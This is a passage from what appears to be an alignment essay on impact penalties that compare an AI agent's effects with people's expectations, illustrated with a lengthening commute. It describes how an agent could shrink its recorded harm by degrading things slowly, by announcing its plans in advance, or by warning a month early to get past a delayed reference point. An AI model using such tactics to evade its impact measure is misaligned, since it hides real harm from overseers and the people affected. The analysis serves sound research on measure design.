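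In the theory behind expectation-based reference points, expected harm still matters. If you expected a 75-minute trip and got one, the gain-loss term $n$ is zero, but the ordinary term $m$ still reflects the 75 minutes you spent in the car. Kőszegi and Rabin included $m$ because people clearly care about more than gains and losses. An expected-behaviour penalty keeps the comparison with expectations but leaves out $m$.

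People used to a danger may also be poor judges of how much worse it has become. *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, which applies the same model to gambles, predicts that people who expect to take a risk become less averse to that risk and to additional ones. On a road where everyone expects speeding, drivers might therefore object less to a further increase in speed.

An agent could also change what people expect. Suppose the other drivers make your commute one minute longer every working day for 60 days, until it takes 75 minutes, and then keep it there for the rest of the 250-day year. With a truncated difference, the total impact depends on how you form your expectations:

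| What you expect each day | Recorded loss over 250 days |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes, as before it all began | 13,230 minutes |
| The same trip as yesterday | 60 minutes |
| Yesterday's trip plus yesterday's increase | 1 minute |

If you expect each day to be like the last, the measure records one minute a day for 60 days and nothing afterwards. A year of terrible commutes then counts the same as one crash. If you notice the trend, only the first day surprises you. Better forecasting makes the recorded harm smaller, which follows from Shah's view that nothing could be impactful to a person with perfect foresight. An agent could reduce the recorded harm faster by announcing its plans. If it warned you on the first morning that the commute would take 75 minutes from then on, and you believed it, the longer trips would match your expectations.

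Kőszegi and Rabin's version offers some protection against last-minute warnings, because their reference point is what a person believed in the recent past. In their example, a person who has long expected to receive \$100 learns five minutes beforehand that she won't. She updates her beliefs at once, but still feels the loss five minutes later. A designer could use the same delay and compare the agent's behaviour with what people expected last month, but a patient agent could get around this by giving its warning a month before it acts. Kőszegi and Rabin admit that deciding what counts as "recent" takes judgement.

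The designer could instead fix the expectation permanently, for example on the day she deploys the agent. The measure would then count the whole of the slow decline, as in the first row of the table, but it would also penalise changes that people wanted. Suppose the city lowers the speed limit to 35 mph and every driver obeys. Your 10-mile commute now takes about 17 minutes, compared with 15 at the expected 40 mph, so the measure records a loss of about 2 minutes every working day. To end that penalty and still count the slow decline, somebody has to update the expected behaviour when the law changes but not when the driving merely gets worse.
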